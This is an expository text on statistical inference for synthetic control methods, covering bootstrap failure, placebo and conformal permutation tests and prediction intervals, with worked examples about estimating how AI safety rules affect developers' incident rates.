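Researchers who don't want to assume that an estimate is normally distributed often use the bootstrap. They draw months at random from the record, with replacement, until they have a new record of the same length, then refit the weights and recalculate the estimate. They repeat the whole process thousands of times and use the spread of the estimates to measure uncertainty. The procedure treats the observed data as if they were the whole population.

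Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, explains why the bootstrap fails when the true parameter is on the boundary of its allowed values. His example is a mean that cannot be negative. The natural estimate is the larger of the sample average and zero. In large samples, the bootstrap recovers the distribution of this estimate if the true mean is positive, but not if it is exactly zero.

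The weight on donor A behaves in the same way. If chance makes the unconstrained estimate 0.2 in the actual record, the resampled estimates vary around 0.2 instead of the true 0, and the constraint binds in only 16% of them, when it should bind in half. If chance makes it −0.2, the constraint binds in 84%. A longer record brings the estimate and its standard deviation closer to zero at the same rate, so these percentages don't improve. *Parameters on the Boundary in Predictive Regression* (Cavaliere, Georgiev and Zanelli, 2024) shows that, at the boundary, the bootstrap distribution converges to a random distribution instead of the correct one. It also shows that some standard bootstraps remain valid for a one-sided test of whether a parameter is on the boundary, and it proposes a modified bootstrap for other cases.

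The usual reference for the bootstrap's failure is Andrews (2000), *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary*. In the published version of her paper, Li (2020) concludes that the standard bootstrap cannot be used for inference with synthetic controls, so she resamples fewer periods than the data contain.

A bootstrap that fails in theory doesn't always produce intervals that are too narrow. *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (Andrews, 1997), a discussion paper, shows that when the true value of a nonnegative mean is zero, two common bootstrap intervals contain it more often than their stated confidence level. In Li's simulations, resampling as many periods as the data contained, which amounts to an ordinary bootstrap of the weights, gave 95% intervals that covered the true effect 93% to 94% of the time. She attributes this close-to-nominal coverage partly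 to the noise after treatment, which is unrelated to the weights and is simulated separately in her procedure.

So the boundary problem can be small in practice when the noise dominates. But those simulations also used a treated unit that the donors could match. When the treated unit instead reacted twice as strongly to the shared forces as any donor did, coverage at the same resample size fell to between 67% and 75%. Resampling reproduces an estimate's random variation, but it can't correct a bias that recurs in every resample.

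### Too many weights for the record

Standard theory lets the record grow while the number of donors stays fixed, so each weight's error fades, and so does their sum. This is a poor description of a study with 100 deployers and 34 months of data. Suppose each weight has an error with standard deviation $c/\sqrt{T_0}$, and the donors' rates after the rule typically differ from their average by d. If the errors are nearly unrelated to one another, their combined effect on the estimate has a standard deviation of about

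$$c\,d\,\sqrt{J/T_0}.$$

The errors partly cancel, but their total still grows with the square root of the number of donors. If the numbers of donors and months both double, the total doesn't shrink. With 34 months of data, the square root of the ratio of donors to months is 0.38 for five developers and 1.7 for 100 deployers.

The simplex constraint limits the damage by keeping the synthetic control between the highest and lowest donors. It also limits the effect of sampling errors in the donors' averages. Fry (2026), in *Orthogonalized Synthetic Controls*, notes that a weighted average of such errors can't exceed the largest of them, which often grows slowly as donors are added. For instance, the largest of five independent normal errors averages about 1.2 standard deviations, and the largest of 100 about 2.5. This is consistent with Spiess and colleagues' finding that larger donor pools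 can improve predictions. But good average accuracy doesn't establish the distribution of the error, which a confidence interval requires.

A large donor pool can also make the noise look smaller than it is. In the Senate example, a standard error calculated from the pre-treatment misses would be zero, although the perfect fits gave widely different estimates of the effect. Li recommends using fewer donors than pre-treatment periods, partly because too many donors make predictions more variable.

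### When the weights never settle

In case 1 of the example with donors A, B and C, half A plus half B fitted as well as C alone, and both gave the same effect. With noise, most of the weight might fall on C in one repetition of history and on A and B in the next. The usual derivation of a normal distribution requires the errors in the fitted weights to shrink towards zero, but here the weights need not approach any fixed value as the record grows. Fry, citing 2012 work by Andrews and Cheng, points out that the estimated effect can then fail to be normally distributed even though the data identify the effect. He also notes that Li's theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes unique weights and a fixed number of donors.

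Suppose, for example, that C is a small developer whose average rate after the rule has a standard deviation of 2, while the average of A and B has a standard deviation of 0.5. There is no other noise, and the fit chooses each mix half the time. Over many repetitions, the estimated effect has a standard deviation of 1.46, which gives an interval of plus or minus 2.9. That interval almost always contains the true effect when the fit uses A and B, but only 85% of the time when it uses C.

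Calculating a separate standard error for each mix would fix this example. It isn't enough in general, because noise in the pre-treatment months both determines which mix the software chooses and makes that mix slightly wrong.

Near-ties are probably more common than exact ones. In the Basque data, most correlations between the regions that received weight and the other regions are close to one. Koo and Guo found that small changes to the pre-treatment data substantially changed which regions received weight. They call this instability and distinguish it from the boundary problem. The two can occur together, since donors enter and leave the synthetic control more often when the fit is unstable.

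In case 2, the data only narrow the effect to a range from −2 to +1. A standard error around one point in that range doesn't account for the other points. Bootstrapping the two ends of the range may not work either. Andrews and Han (2009), in *Invalidity of the bootstrap and the m out of n bootstrap*, studied models in which inequalities restrict a parameter to a range. They found that using the bootstrap directly to construct the ends of a confidence interval is not valid in general, and that drawing smaller resamples didn't solve the problem.

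### A valid confidence set for the weights

*Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight* (Canen and Song, 2025) measures the uncertainty in the weights without assuming that their estimates are normally distributed. It tests every possible set of weights and keeps those that the test doesn't reject.

Their test relies on the fact that, if w is the best mix, shifting a little weight between two donors that already have some can't improve the fit, and neither can shifting weight to a donor that has none. For each candidate w, the researcher estimates how the fit would respond to such shifts. These estimates are approximately normal even when the fitted weights are not. The researcher measures how far they depart from the pattern a best fit requires and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal errors. The number of squared errors in the sum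 depends on how many constraints bind.

The method works whether or not the weights are unique, and it needs no simulations or tuning. Canen and Song tested it with three, five and seven donor groups and ten pre-treatment periods. The 95% confidence sets contained the true weights 94.5% to 96.1% of the time when all the weights were positive, and 95.3% to 99.7% of the time when some could be zero.

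However, their synthetic control example assumes a few groups with many individuals in each, such as states with thousands of survey respondents. The uncertainty comes from sampling those individuals. A similar method might work for AI if an auditor read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from each developer every month. It would not work with a complete log of incidents, because a complete log has no sampling error.

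The researcher also needs to turn the confidence set for the weights into an interval for the effect, and its width depends on the outcomes after the rule. Suppose the set allows A's weight to be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, with the remainder on B. If A and B have the same rate after the rule, this uncertainty doesn't affect the estimate. If their rates differ by 5 incidents, it moves the estimate by up to 0.5, and if they differ by 30, by up to 3. The researcher therefore has to calculate the effect for all the weights in the confidence set and allow for the noise in each estimate.

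Canen and Song do this for Alaska, which raised its minimum wage from $5.65 to $7.15 in 2003. They compared average family income there with that of a weighted mix of five other states and built a 99.5% confidence set for the weights. For each set of weights inside it, they calculated a 95.5% interval for the gap in income, then combined these intervals. The two error rates, 0.5% and 4.5%, add up to 5%, so the combined interval has at least 95% coverage in large samples. Kansas's weight was between 0.82 and 0.88, and the interval for the gap ran from a 1.8% to a 7.3% fall in family income.

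This interval accounts for the weights and the survey sampling, but not for other shocks to Alaska in 2003, such as a fall in oil revenue that didn't affect Kansas.

### Shocks that last for months

Suppose someone gave the researcher the correct weights. The only remaining error would be the average of the shocks after the rule, but the researcher would still need to know how variable that average is. If the shocks in different months are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{T_1}$. But a trick for getting round a chatbot's safeguards that works in March may well still work in April. With a correlation of $\rho_k$ between shocks k months apart, the variance of the average is

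$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{v})=\frac{\sigma^2}{T_1}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{T_1-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{T_1}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

If there are 12 months of data after the rule, and the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring months, 0.25 between months two apart and so on, the true variance is 2.67 times what the simple formula gives. The true standard deviation is therefore 1.6 times the formula's value, and a 95% interval that treats the months as unrelated would contain the true effect only 77% of the time.

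The researcher can estimate the correlation, but with 12 months of data the standard error is about 0.25, and estimates from short series tend to be too low. An estimate of 0.2 would multiply the standard deviation by 1.2, while an estimate of 0.7 would multiply it by 2.1.

Testing for correlation first does not help much. Li's method assumes that the shocks are unrelated over time. She tested this assumption in a study of how opening a showroom affected an eyewear company's sales in Columbus, Ohio. The test did not reject it (p = 0.096), but with only 20 weeks of data after the opening, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. With 14 months of data since the SB 53 signature, it would have to exceed 0.52, so a test would probably miss the correlation in the example above.

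More general methods estimate the long-run variance, which is σ² times the bracket's limit as the series grows, without assuming a particular pattern of correlation. Standard theory then treats this estimate as exact. Fry argues that this is especially doubtful for synthetic controls, which researchers often apply to short series with strong dependence over time. He allows for the error in the variance estimate by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution. In his study of Sweden's carbon pricing, the variance estimate is about as reliable as one based on four independent squared errors, so the multiplier rises to 2.78 and the interval becomes about 41% wider.

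## Tests that permute developers or time periods

With only one treated unit, conventional standard errors can be much less reliable than in a short series. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a comparison of one treated unit with 100 untreated ones, and a standard 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis 84% of the time. A single treated observation always equals its own average, so it provides no information about how much treated outcomes vary.

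To judge how far the treated developer's incident rate might differ from the synthetic control by chance, a researcher can use the gaps at other developers or the treated developer's own gaps before the rule. Permutation tests count how often these gaps are at least as large as the one after the rule, so they don't need a standard error.

### The placebo test

In the tobacco study, Abadie and colleagues repeated the analysis for each donor state as if it had passed the law. For an AI rule, the researcher takes the first donor, pretends that it adopted the rule on the treated developer's date, and fits a synthetic control to it from all the other developers. She does the same for every other donor. For each developer j, she divides the mean squared gap after that date by the mean squared gap before it:

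$$R_j=\frac{\frac{1}{T_1}\sum_{t>T_0}\big(Y_{jt}-\hat{Y}_{jt}\big)^2}{\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t\le T_0}\big(Y_{jt}-\hat{Y}_{jt}\big)^2},$$

where $\hat{Y}_{jt}$ is developer j's synthetic control. The p-value is the share of developers, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated developer's:

$$p=\frac{1}{J+1}\sum_{j=1}^{J+1}\mathbf{1}\{R_j\ge R_1\}.$$

The division matters because some developers are harder to match than others. A small donor whose rate fluctuates widely will have large gaps after the adoption date, but also before it.

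In an invented example with eight donors, the treated developer's mean squared gap is 0.5 before the rule and 4.5 after, which gives a ratio of 9. The highest ratio among the donors is 5. The treated developer ranks first of nine, so the p-value is 1/9, or about 0.11.

The smallest p-value this test can produce is also 0.11, so it could not reject at the 5% level even if the rule had ended all incidents overnight. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 donors, and with five donors the minimum is 0.17. A one-sided test doesn't lower the minimum, because the treated developer can still rank no higher than first.

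Firpo and Possebom (2018), in *Synthetic Control Method*, compared ways of ranking the units in simulations with 20 regions, 15 periods before treatment and 10 after. When the effect grew by half a standard deviation each period, a 10% test detected it 53% of the time using the ratio, 43% using the average absolute gap, and 87% using the average gap divided by its standard error. But the last statistic can miss an effect that is positive at first and negative later. A reporting duty could produce this pattern if it first raised the number of recorded incidents and then reduced the true number.

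### Adoption as if at random

The placebo p-value is exact, even with very few donors, if every developer was equally likely to be the treated one. Under the sharp null hypothesis, the rule would have had no effect on any developer in any period, so the nine ratios would have been the same whichever developer had adopted it. Under random adoption, the treated developer therefore has a one in nine chance of ranking first.

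Developers don't adopt AI safety practices at random. A company preparing to release agents that can spend its customers' money has more reason than its competitors to adopt a new safeguard, and its incident rate is about to change anyway. Suppose this company is three times as likely to adopt as each of the eight others, and its incident rate will diverge most. The treated developer then ranks first with probability 3/11, or 27%, even if the safeguard has no effect. Laws don't select developers at random either. SB 53 selects them by computing power and revenue, so a small developer in the donor pool had no chance of being treated.

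Liu and Xu (2026), in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals*, show that the test can also be valid without random adoption if the prediction errors are exchangeable across units. This means that swapping the units' labels would not change the errors' joint distribution. A treated developer whose rule had no effect must therefore be no harder to predict than a donor, which seems doubtful for a frontier developer compared with smaller companies. In Liu and Xu's simulations, synthetic control intervals covered the true effect too rarely when the treated unit was more sensitive than any control to a drifting shared force.

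Noise can cause a similar problem. Dividing by the earlier gaps corrects for a donor that is always noisy, but not for a developer that becomes noisier after the adoption date. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) cites a result by Hahn and Shi that the placebo test controls false positives only under restrictive conditions on the error distribution.

Firpo and Possebom measure how unequal the chances of adoption would have to be to overturn a result. In the worst case they consider, every unit that ranks at least as high as the treated one gets a weight of $e^{\phi}$, and every other unit gets a weight of 1. The p-value is then the high-ranking units' share of the total weight. In the example with eight donors, only the treated developer ranks that high, so

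$$p(\phi)=\frac{e^{\phi}}{e^{\phi}+8}.$$

If all the developers were equally likely to adopt the rule, φ is 0 and the p-value is 0.11. If the treated developer was twice as likely to adopt it as each of the others, the p-value rises to 0.20.

Firpo and Possebom apply this sensitivity analysis to the Basque data, after excluding three regions that the method matched poorly before the violence. The p-value is 2/14, or 0.14. Weights only 64% larger raise it to 3/14, and they conclude that the result is not very robust. In a study of a voluntary AI safeguard, companies would probably differ more than that in how likely they were to adopt it. The sensitivity analysis can't estimate those differences, so the researcher would have to judge them from other evidence.

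### Turning the test into an interval

To get a confidence interval, the researcher runs the placebo test once for each candidate effect. For a candidate c, she subtracts c from the treated developer's incident rate in every month after the rule. If c is the true effect, this recovers the rate without the rule, and the treated developer should no longer stand out. The confidence interval consists of every c that the test doesn't reject.

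In the example, suppose the gap after the rule averages −2 and varies around that average with a variance of 0.5, which gives the mean square of 4.5. After the researcher subtracts c, the treated developer's ratio is

$$R_1(c)=\frac{(-2-c)^2+0.5}{0.5}.$$

If the donors' ratios stay the same, the treated developer no longer ranks first when this ratio falls to 5 or below, which happens for c between about −3.4 and −0.6. The test rejects every value of c outside that range at the 1/9 level, so the range is an 89% confidence interval. The 95% interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, because no candidate effect can have a p-value below 0.11.

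Liu and Xu construct these sets for one period at a time, so the set for March doesn't depend on what the rule did in April. With N developers in total and an error rate of γ, they guarantee coverage of at least

$$1-\frac{\lfloor\gamma N\rfloor}{N},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For nine developers and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives 100%, which is a guarantee that only an infinite interval can meet.

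### Leaving out pairs of developers

One shortcut is to leave the treated developer out of the count, so that the p-value is zero whenever that developer ranks first. Lei and Sudijono (2024) point out in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* that this only hides the problem. With nine developers and random adoption, a supposed 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis 11% of the time. Another option is to subtract a random amount from the p-value. This gives the correct error rate, but a researcher could try different random seeds until the result is significant.

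Lei and Sudijono's own method compares the treated developer with two donors at a time. The researcher uses the remaining six donors to fit a synthetic control to each of these three developers, and notes which of the three has the largest ratio. She repeats this for every pair of donors. The p-value is the share of these comparisons in which the treated developer doesn't have the largest ratio.

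Eight donors form 28 pairs, so the p-value moves in steps of 1/28, or 0.036, instead of 1/9. A treated developer that wins 27 of its 28 matches has a p-value of 0.036, so the test rejects at the 5% level.

Despite the finer scale, Lei and Sudijono prove only that, under random adoption, the 5% test with nine developers rejects a true null hypothesis at most 1/9 of the time. If the rule does nothing, the incident data are the same whichever developer adopts it. In any such dataset, at most one of the nine developers can win the 27 of 28 matches needed to reject. The test therefore rejects only if such a developer exists and happens to be the adopter, which has a probability of at most 1/9.

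The overall error rate therefore stays below 5% if such a dominant developer appears in fewer than 45% of the datasets that might have occurred. Dominant developers could easily be more common than that in AI incident data, since one company's badly tested agent might push its incident rate far above everyone else's.

Lei and Sudijono got more encouraging results in simulations that used smaller samples of units from the tobacco, Basque and German datasets. In cases where the ordinary placebo test could never reject, the new test's average error rate was below the intended level, although in samples of 14 countries from the German data the rate came much closer to the shortcut's 1/14. Each average comes from only 20 samples. The new test also detected large effects more often than the shortcut.

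This gain in power comes partly from excluding the treated developer from the donors' synthetic controls. In an ordinary placebo test, a donor's synthetic control may include the treated developer. If one donor's synthetic control consists entirely of the treated developer, a rule that lowers the treated developer's rate by 2 also creates a gap of 2 for that donor, so even a very large effect might not make the treated developer rank first.

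Lei and Sudijono also reanalysed the three original datasets. The last column of the table below gives Γ, the factor by which adoption probabilities could be above or below equal probability before the new test's p-value might exceed 0.05.

| Study | Units | Placebo p-value | Leave-two-out p-value | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's tobacco law | 39 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 1.4 |
| German reunification | 17 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 1.1 |
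| Terrorism in the Basque Country | 17 | 0.41 | 0.67 | Not significant |

For Germany, the new method makes the result significant at the 5% level, but the proven upper limit on the false positive rate is still 1/17, or 5.9%. The conclusion would also be in doubt if adoption probabilities differed from equal by just 10%. The Basque p-value of 0.41 is much higher than Firpo and Possebom's 0.14, partly because they used a different statistic and fewer regions. A researcher who chooses the statistic and regions after seeing the results can easily pick the more convenient p-value.

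Leaving out three or more donors at a time gives a still finer scale. With eight donors, there are 56 groups of three, but only five donors remain for each fit. The guarantee also doesn't improve, because Lei and Sudijono's general bound never falls below 1/9 with nine developers, however many are left out.

### Comparing the treated developer with its own past

Alvarez and colleagues describe a trade-off between using information from other units and using information from other periods. Methods that use other units usually need many of them, with errors distributed like the treated unit's, while methods that use other periods usually need a long record in which the errors behave the same way throughout. A study of AI developers has few donors and a short record, but it will probably have more months than donors.

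Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, permute periods instead of units. They call their test conformal because it draws on conformal prediction, a set of methods for judging whether a new observation fits in with earlier ones. With 16 quarters before a rule and four after, it works like this:

1. Choose an effect for each quarter after the rule, such as zero in all four, and subtract it from the treated developer's incident rate.
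2. Fit the weights to all 20 quarters of the adjusted data and calculate the 20 gaps.
3. Average the absolute gaps over the last four quarters.
4. Arrange the gaps in a circle, move each one along by a quarter, and average the four that now occupy the last places. Continue until the gaps are back where they started.
5. The p-value is the share of the 20 arrangements in which this average is at least as large as the actual one.

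With 20 quarters, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. To reject at the 5% level, the average gap in the four quarters after the rule must be larger than in any other run of four consecutive quarters, counting the last quarter as next to the first. Six of the 19 other runs include some of the treated quarters, so a real effect raises their averages too. Monthly data allow smaller p-values. The ideal ChatGPT record, with 34 months before the governor signed SB 53 and 14 after, would allow a p-value as low as 1/48, or 0.021.

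If the shocks in different quarters are unrelated, the researcher can shuffle the gaps freely instead of moving them in order. There are 4,845 ways to choose which four gaps come last, so the p-value can be as low as 0.0002. But a jailbreak that works for several months produces a run of large gaps. Free shuffling breaks up these runs, which makes the run after the rule look more unusual than it is. Moving the gaps in order keeps nearly all the runs intact.

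The earlier methods fitted the weights only to data from before the rule. This test fits them to all 20 quarters because weights fitted only to the first 16 would tend to overfit, leaving larger gaps in the last four even without an effect. In simulations by Chernozhukov and colleagues with one period after treatment, fitting to all the data gave more accurate error rates with 19 periods before treatment than fitting only to the data from before treatment gave with 99.

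The drawback is that the weights can absorb part of a real effect when the researcher tests the hypothesis of no effect. If some mix of donors fits all 20 quarters perfectly, every gap is zero and the test can't reject that hypothesis.

The method also works with other ways of fitting the weights. In *Single Proxy Synthetic Control*, Park and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023) treat the donors' outcomes as error-prone measurements of the outcome the treated unit would have had without treatment, to address the bias that noise causes in ordinary weights. They combine this with conformal inference, which doesn't need many observations after treatment.

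### What has to stay stable

The conformal test assumes that, if the rule had no effect, the gaps would have behaved the same way after it as before. It doesn't require random adoption, or a good synthetic control for any developer except the treated one. If the gaps are exchangeable over time, the test is exact even when the weights are wrong. If they are related from month to month, the test is approximately valid as long as their distribution stays stable, the relationship weakens as the months get further apart, and the fitted synthetic control is close to the correct one. Incident rates can trend upwards as long as the synthetic control follows the trend.

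AI incident data could violate this assumption in either direction. If the treated developer's usage quadruples while its true incident rate stays the same, the standard deviation of its count doubles, so the standard deviation of its rate halves. The noisy gaps from its early months then hide a real effect later. If the developer moves into autonomous agents soon after the rule, its rate may become more erratic, and the test will reject too often. In Liu and Xu's simulations, the coverage of the conformal method fell well below the stated level when errors became noisier after treatment or drifted without returning to an average. Adopting a safeguard because of an incident also breaks the assumption, since the months before adoption are unusual.

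Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest modelling changes in the noise and then permuting standardised gaps, but leave the details to future research. For incident rates, a natural first step would be to divide each gap by the standard deviation implied by that month's usage.

They also recommend a formal version of the holdout check on the fitted weights, which applies the test to data from before the rule as if the rule had begun a few months early. A rejection suggests a problem, such as anticipation of the rule or a change in the developer's products.

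### One period after the rule

Cao and Dowd adapt Andrews's 2003 test for a break at the end of a series. The researcher fits the weights and a constant to data from before the rule, then squares the gap in the first period after it. For comparison, she squares the gap in each earlier period, preferably after refitting the weights without that period. The 5% test rejects if the new squared gap is larger than the 95th percentile of the earlier ones.

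With 16 earlier quarters, the 5% test rejects only if the new squared gap is larger than all 16 earlier ones. If all 17 were equally likely to be the largest, this would happen by chance 1/17 of the time, so the error rate would be about 5.9%. Cao and Dowd prove that the error rate approaches 5% as the number of periods before the rule grows, even with only one period after it. Like the conformal test, theirs requires stable gaps but not similar errors across developers. They also extend it to allow for spillovers to donors.

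These tests are therefore most useful soon after a rule starts, before there are enough later months for methods that average over them. With only one period of data after the rule starts, the tests can't average out that period's shock. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a 5% test detects an effect of two standard deviations only about half the time.

### No effect in any period, or no effect on average

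Fry points out that the placebo, conformal and end-of-sample tests are designed for the sharp null hypothesis of no effect in any period after treatment. Rejecting it means there was an effect in at least one period, but doesn't establish that the average effect differs from zero, which a regulator deciding whether to keep a rule would usually want to know.

Suppose a reporting duty changes the recorded incident rate by +2, +1, −1 and −2 over four quarters, because detection improves first and safety improves later. The average effect is zero, but the sharp null hypothesis of no effect in any quarter is false, and a test based on absolute gaps may well reject it. That rejection would not be evidence that the duty reduced recorded incidents over the year.

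A rule that works slowly causes a different problem, because the confidence interval can narrow when its assumption of a constant effect is wrong. In the eight-donor example, the interval for a constant effect of −2 extended 1.4 in each direction. Suppose the effect instead grows from 0 to −1, −2 and −3 over four quarters, with the same noise and donor ratios. No constant fits this pattern well, so the test rejects more constants, and the interval extends only 0.9 in each direction from the average effect of −1.5. If the effect grows from 0 to −2, −4 and −6, the test rejects every constant and the interval is empty.

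Firpo and Possebom also construct confidence sets for effects that grow by a constant amount each period, which would suit a safeguard that a developer introduces product by product. The researcher must choose the effect's shape over time before looking at the gaps, but it is hard to know in advance whether a new safety team will take three months or a year to make a difference.

Testing each quarter separately avoids having to choose a shape. For example, the conformal test can compare only the fourth quarter after the rule with the 16 quarters before the rule, leaving out the early quarters when the rule had hardly begun to work. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/17, or 0.059, so the test can't reject at the 5% level. Testing all four quarters and reporting the most striking result would require an even smaller p-value, usually 0.05 divided by four, or 0.0125.

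Chernozhukov and colleagues offer a version of the conformal test that tests the average effect directly. The researcher averages the data into blocks as long as the period after the rule, then applies the test to the blocks. Sixteen quarters before the rule and four after it make only five blocks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/5. With eight donors and only five blocks, the weights might also fit every block perfectly, which would leave no gaps to compare. To reach a p-value of 0.05 with one year of data after the rule, the researcher would need 19 years of data before it. California's cigarette data went back that far, but ChatGPT won't have 19 years of data until the end of 2041.

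## Intervals that account for estimated weights

Most of the permutation tests don't target the average effect of a rule. To put an interval around the effect's size, a researcher must estimate how wrong the fitted weights could be and how noisy the months after the rule are. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of methods for following many units over time, reports no consensus on the best way to do this. The available methods cover different effects and need different amounts of data. The test case here is ten developers, one of them treated, with the ideal ChatGPT record of 34 months before the governor signed SB 53 and 14 months after.

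### Prediction intervals for a single month

Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2019), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, split the error in one month's estimated effect into two parts:

$$\hat{\tau}_t-\tau_t=\sum_j\left(w_j-\hat{w}_j\right)Y_{jt}+e_t.$$

Here w is the best set of weights that the simplex constraint allows, and $e_t$ is the error those weights would leave in month t. A researcher could find w only with unlimited data. Even the best mix of donors may be a poor match, in which case $e_t$ includes the mismatch.

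To bound the error from the weights, the method uses the fact that the fitted weights match the pre-rule record at least as well as the best weights do. If $\delta_j=\hat{w}_j-w_j$ is the error in the weight on donor j, this implies

$$\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\Big(\sum_j\delta_jY_{jt}\Big)^2\le 2\sum_jG_j\delta_j,$$

where $G_j$ is the average of the best mix's miss times donor j's rate over the months before the rule. If the treated developer happened to exceed the best mix whenever donor j's rate was high, $G_j$ is large and the fit tends to give j too much weight. Nobody observes $G_j$, so the researcher simulates it:

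1. Set fitted weights that are very close to zero to exactly zero. From there, these donors can only gain weight.
2. Draw a random value of $G_j$ for every donor from a normal distribution, with variances and correlations estimated from the gaps before the rule.
3. Among all the weight changes that satisfy both the inequality and the simplex constraint, find the ones that raise and lower the synthetic control the most in month t.
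4. Repeat this many times and take percentiles of the highest and lowest values.

The resulting bounds can be lopsided, and should be when a donor's best weight is zero. In the earlier example with donors A and B, the correct weight on A was 0, the unconstrained estimate had a standard deviation of 0.2, and A had 5 more incidents than B after the rule. Errors in the weights could therefore make the synthetic control too high but never too low. The simulation would extend a 95% interval upwards by about 3.9 incidents and not at all downwards. This is twice as far as necessary, because with two donors the inequality allows errors up to twice the fit's actual error. Cattaneo and colleagues accept wide intervals in return for a guarantee that doesn't require the weights to be normally distributed.

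The post-rule noise $e_t$ is harder to bound, since nobody observes what the treated developer's rate would have been that month without the rule. Three methods estimate a bound from the gaps before the rule. The most cautious assumes only that large shocks are no more common than a normal distribution's tails would allow, which gives a 95% bound of 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 if the noise were exactly normal. Another standardises the earlier gaps and takes their percentiles. The third uses quantile regression to let the percentiles depend on the donors' rates. With 34 months of data, the 2.5th percentile depends almost entirely on the most extreme month.

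All three assume that shocks after the rule resemble those before it. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the assumed noise until the interval includes zero, then judging whether that much noise is plausible. The researcher combines the two parts by adding the bounds and adding their error rates, so two 95% bounds make a 90% interval.

The interval is a prediction interval because its target is the effect in one particular month, which is random. The effect in March, for example, depends on the shocks that March would have brought without the rule, and data from other months cannot reveal them. A longer record shrinks the error from the weights towards zero but does not reduce the noise from these shocks. A confidence interval for the average effect, by contrast, would narrow as more months accumulated before and after the rule. *scpi* (2022), which documents the method's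 software, calls the target a "predictand" to distinguish it from a fixed parameter.

The distinction also matters for permutation tests. *On the relationship between prediction intervals, tests of sharp nulls* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2025) shows that methods for a constant effect are closely related to methods for these other targets. If the effect varies at random, the interval from inverting a permutation test that assumes a constant effect may no longer be valid for the average effect, but it can still be valid as a prediction interval.

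A single month of AI incident data contains very little information. A developer with 3 recorded incidents a month has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the noise alone gives a 95% bound of 3.3 incidents with normal percentiles and 4.6 with the cautious method. Even if a rule ended all incidents, the interval for one month would include zero.

Cattaneo and colleagues tested the method with 100 periods before treatment and ten donors. Coverage was good, and in several settings it was higher than the intended 90%. In the tobacco data, California's cigarette sales were generally below the range predicted without the law. When they analysed growth rates instead of levels, only 1989 stood out.

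*Uncertainty Quantification in Synthetic Controls with Staggered Treatment Adoption* (2022) extends the method to units that adopt at different dates, with intervals for several definitions of the effect. This would suit the voluntary safety frameworks, which companies adopted at different dates. But averaging over adopters helps less than it seems to. Meta would be a donor for both Anthropic and OpenAI until it published its own framework, so a bad month at Meta would make both earlier frameworks look more effective.

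### Subsampling the months

Li's 2020 method does target the average effect. It repairs the bootstrap's failure at the boundary by refitting the weights to fewer months than the record contains. The researcher draws m of the $T_0$ months, refits the weights to get $\hat{w}^*$, and calculates

$$\frac{1}{T_1}\sum_{t>T_0}v^*_t-\sqrt{\frac{m}{T_0}}\sum_j\left(\hat{w}^*_j-\hat{w}_j\right)\bar{Y}_j,$$

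where the $v^*_t$ are simulated shocks after the rule and $\bar{Y}_j$ is donor j's average rate after it. The square root scales the errors down, because weights fitted to m months are noisier than weights fitted to all of them. After many repetitions, she subtracts the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles from the estimated effect to get the two ends of the interval.

Smaller resamples help because their own noise is large relative to the chance error in the full record. In the example with donor A, the constraint should bind half the time, but it bound in only 16% of full-size resamples when chance had pushed the unconstrained estimate up to 0.2. With a quarter as many months, the resampled weights vary twice as much and the constraint binds in 31% of resamples. With a sixteenth as many, it binds in 40%.

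A sixteenth of 34 months is about two, which is far too few to fit weights on nine donors, and even a quarter is only eight or nine. Theory requires m to grow with the record while shrinking as a share of it, but a researcher with 34 months can't use that condition to choose m.

*Synthetic Control Method with Mixed Frequency Data* (2026) follows Li but draws runs of consecutive months, so that shocks lasting several months stay together. It applies subsampling only to the error from the weights, noting that subsampling the whole estimate is generally ineffective. *A Method of Moments Approach to Asymptotically Unbiased Synthetic Controls* (2023) justifies a similar method for cases with many weights that may be only partially identified, which Li's theory doesn't cover. This justification requires stronger conditions than the paper's estimator otherwise needs.

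### A t-test with held-out months

The economists who developed the conformal test have also proposed a t-test for the average effect. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Practical and robust t-test based inference for synthetic control and related methods*, divide the record before the rule into K blocks of consecutive months. Each block $H_k$ has r months, where r is the smaller of $T_0/K$ (rounded down) and $T_1$. The researcher fits weights $\hat{w}_{(k)}$ without block k, then subtracts the average gap in that block from the average gap after the rule:

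$$\hat{\tau}_k=\frac{1}{T_1}\sum_{t>T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j\hat{w}_{(k),j}Y_{jt}\Big)-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{t\in H_k}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j\hat{w}_{(k),j}Y_{jt}\Big).$$

The subtraction removes bias caused by errors in the weights if the differences between donors stay constant. If a donor with 5 more incidents than the others gets too much weight, the synthetic control is too high by the same amount in the held-out months as after the rule, so the error cancels. If that difference grows from 5 to 8 after the rule, the error cancels only partly.

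The final estimate $\hat{\tau}$ is the average of the K values, and the interval is

$$\hat{\tau}\pm t_{K-1}\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{r}{T_1}},$$

where s is the sample standard deviation of the K values. The multiplier $t_{K-1}$ comes from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. All K estimates use the same months after the rule, so the differences between them reflect only the noise in the held-out blocks. The term $r/T_1$ adds the noise after the rule. No separate estimate of how long shocks last is necessary, because each block average already includes the effect of persistent shocks.

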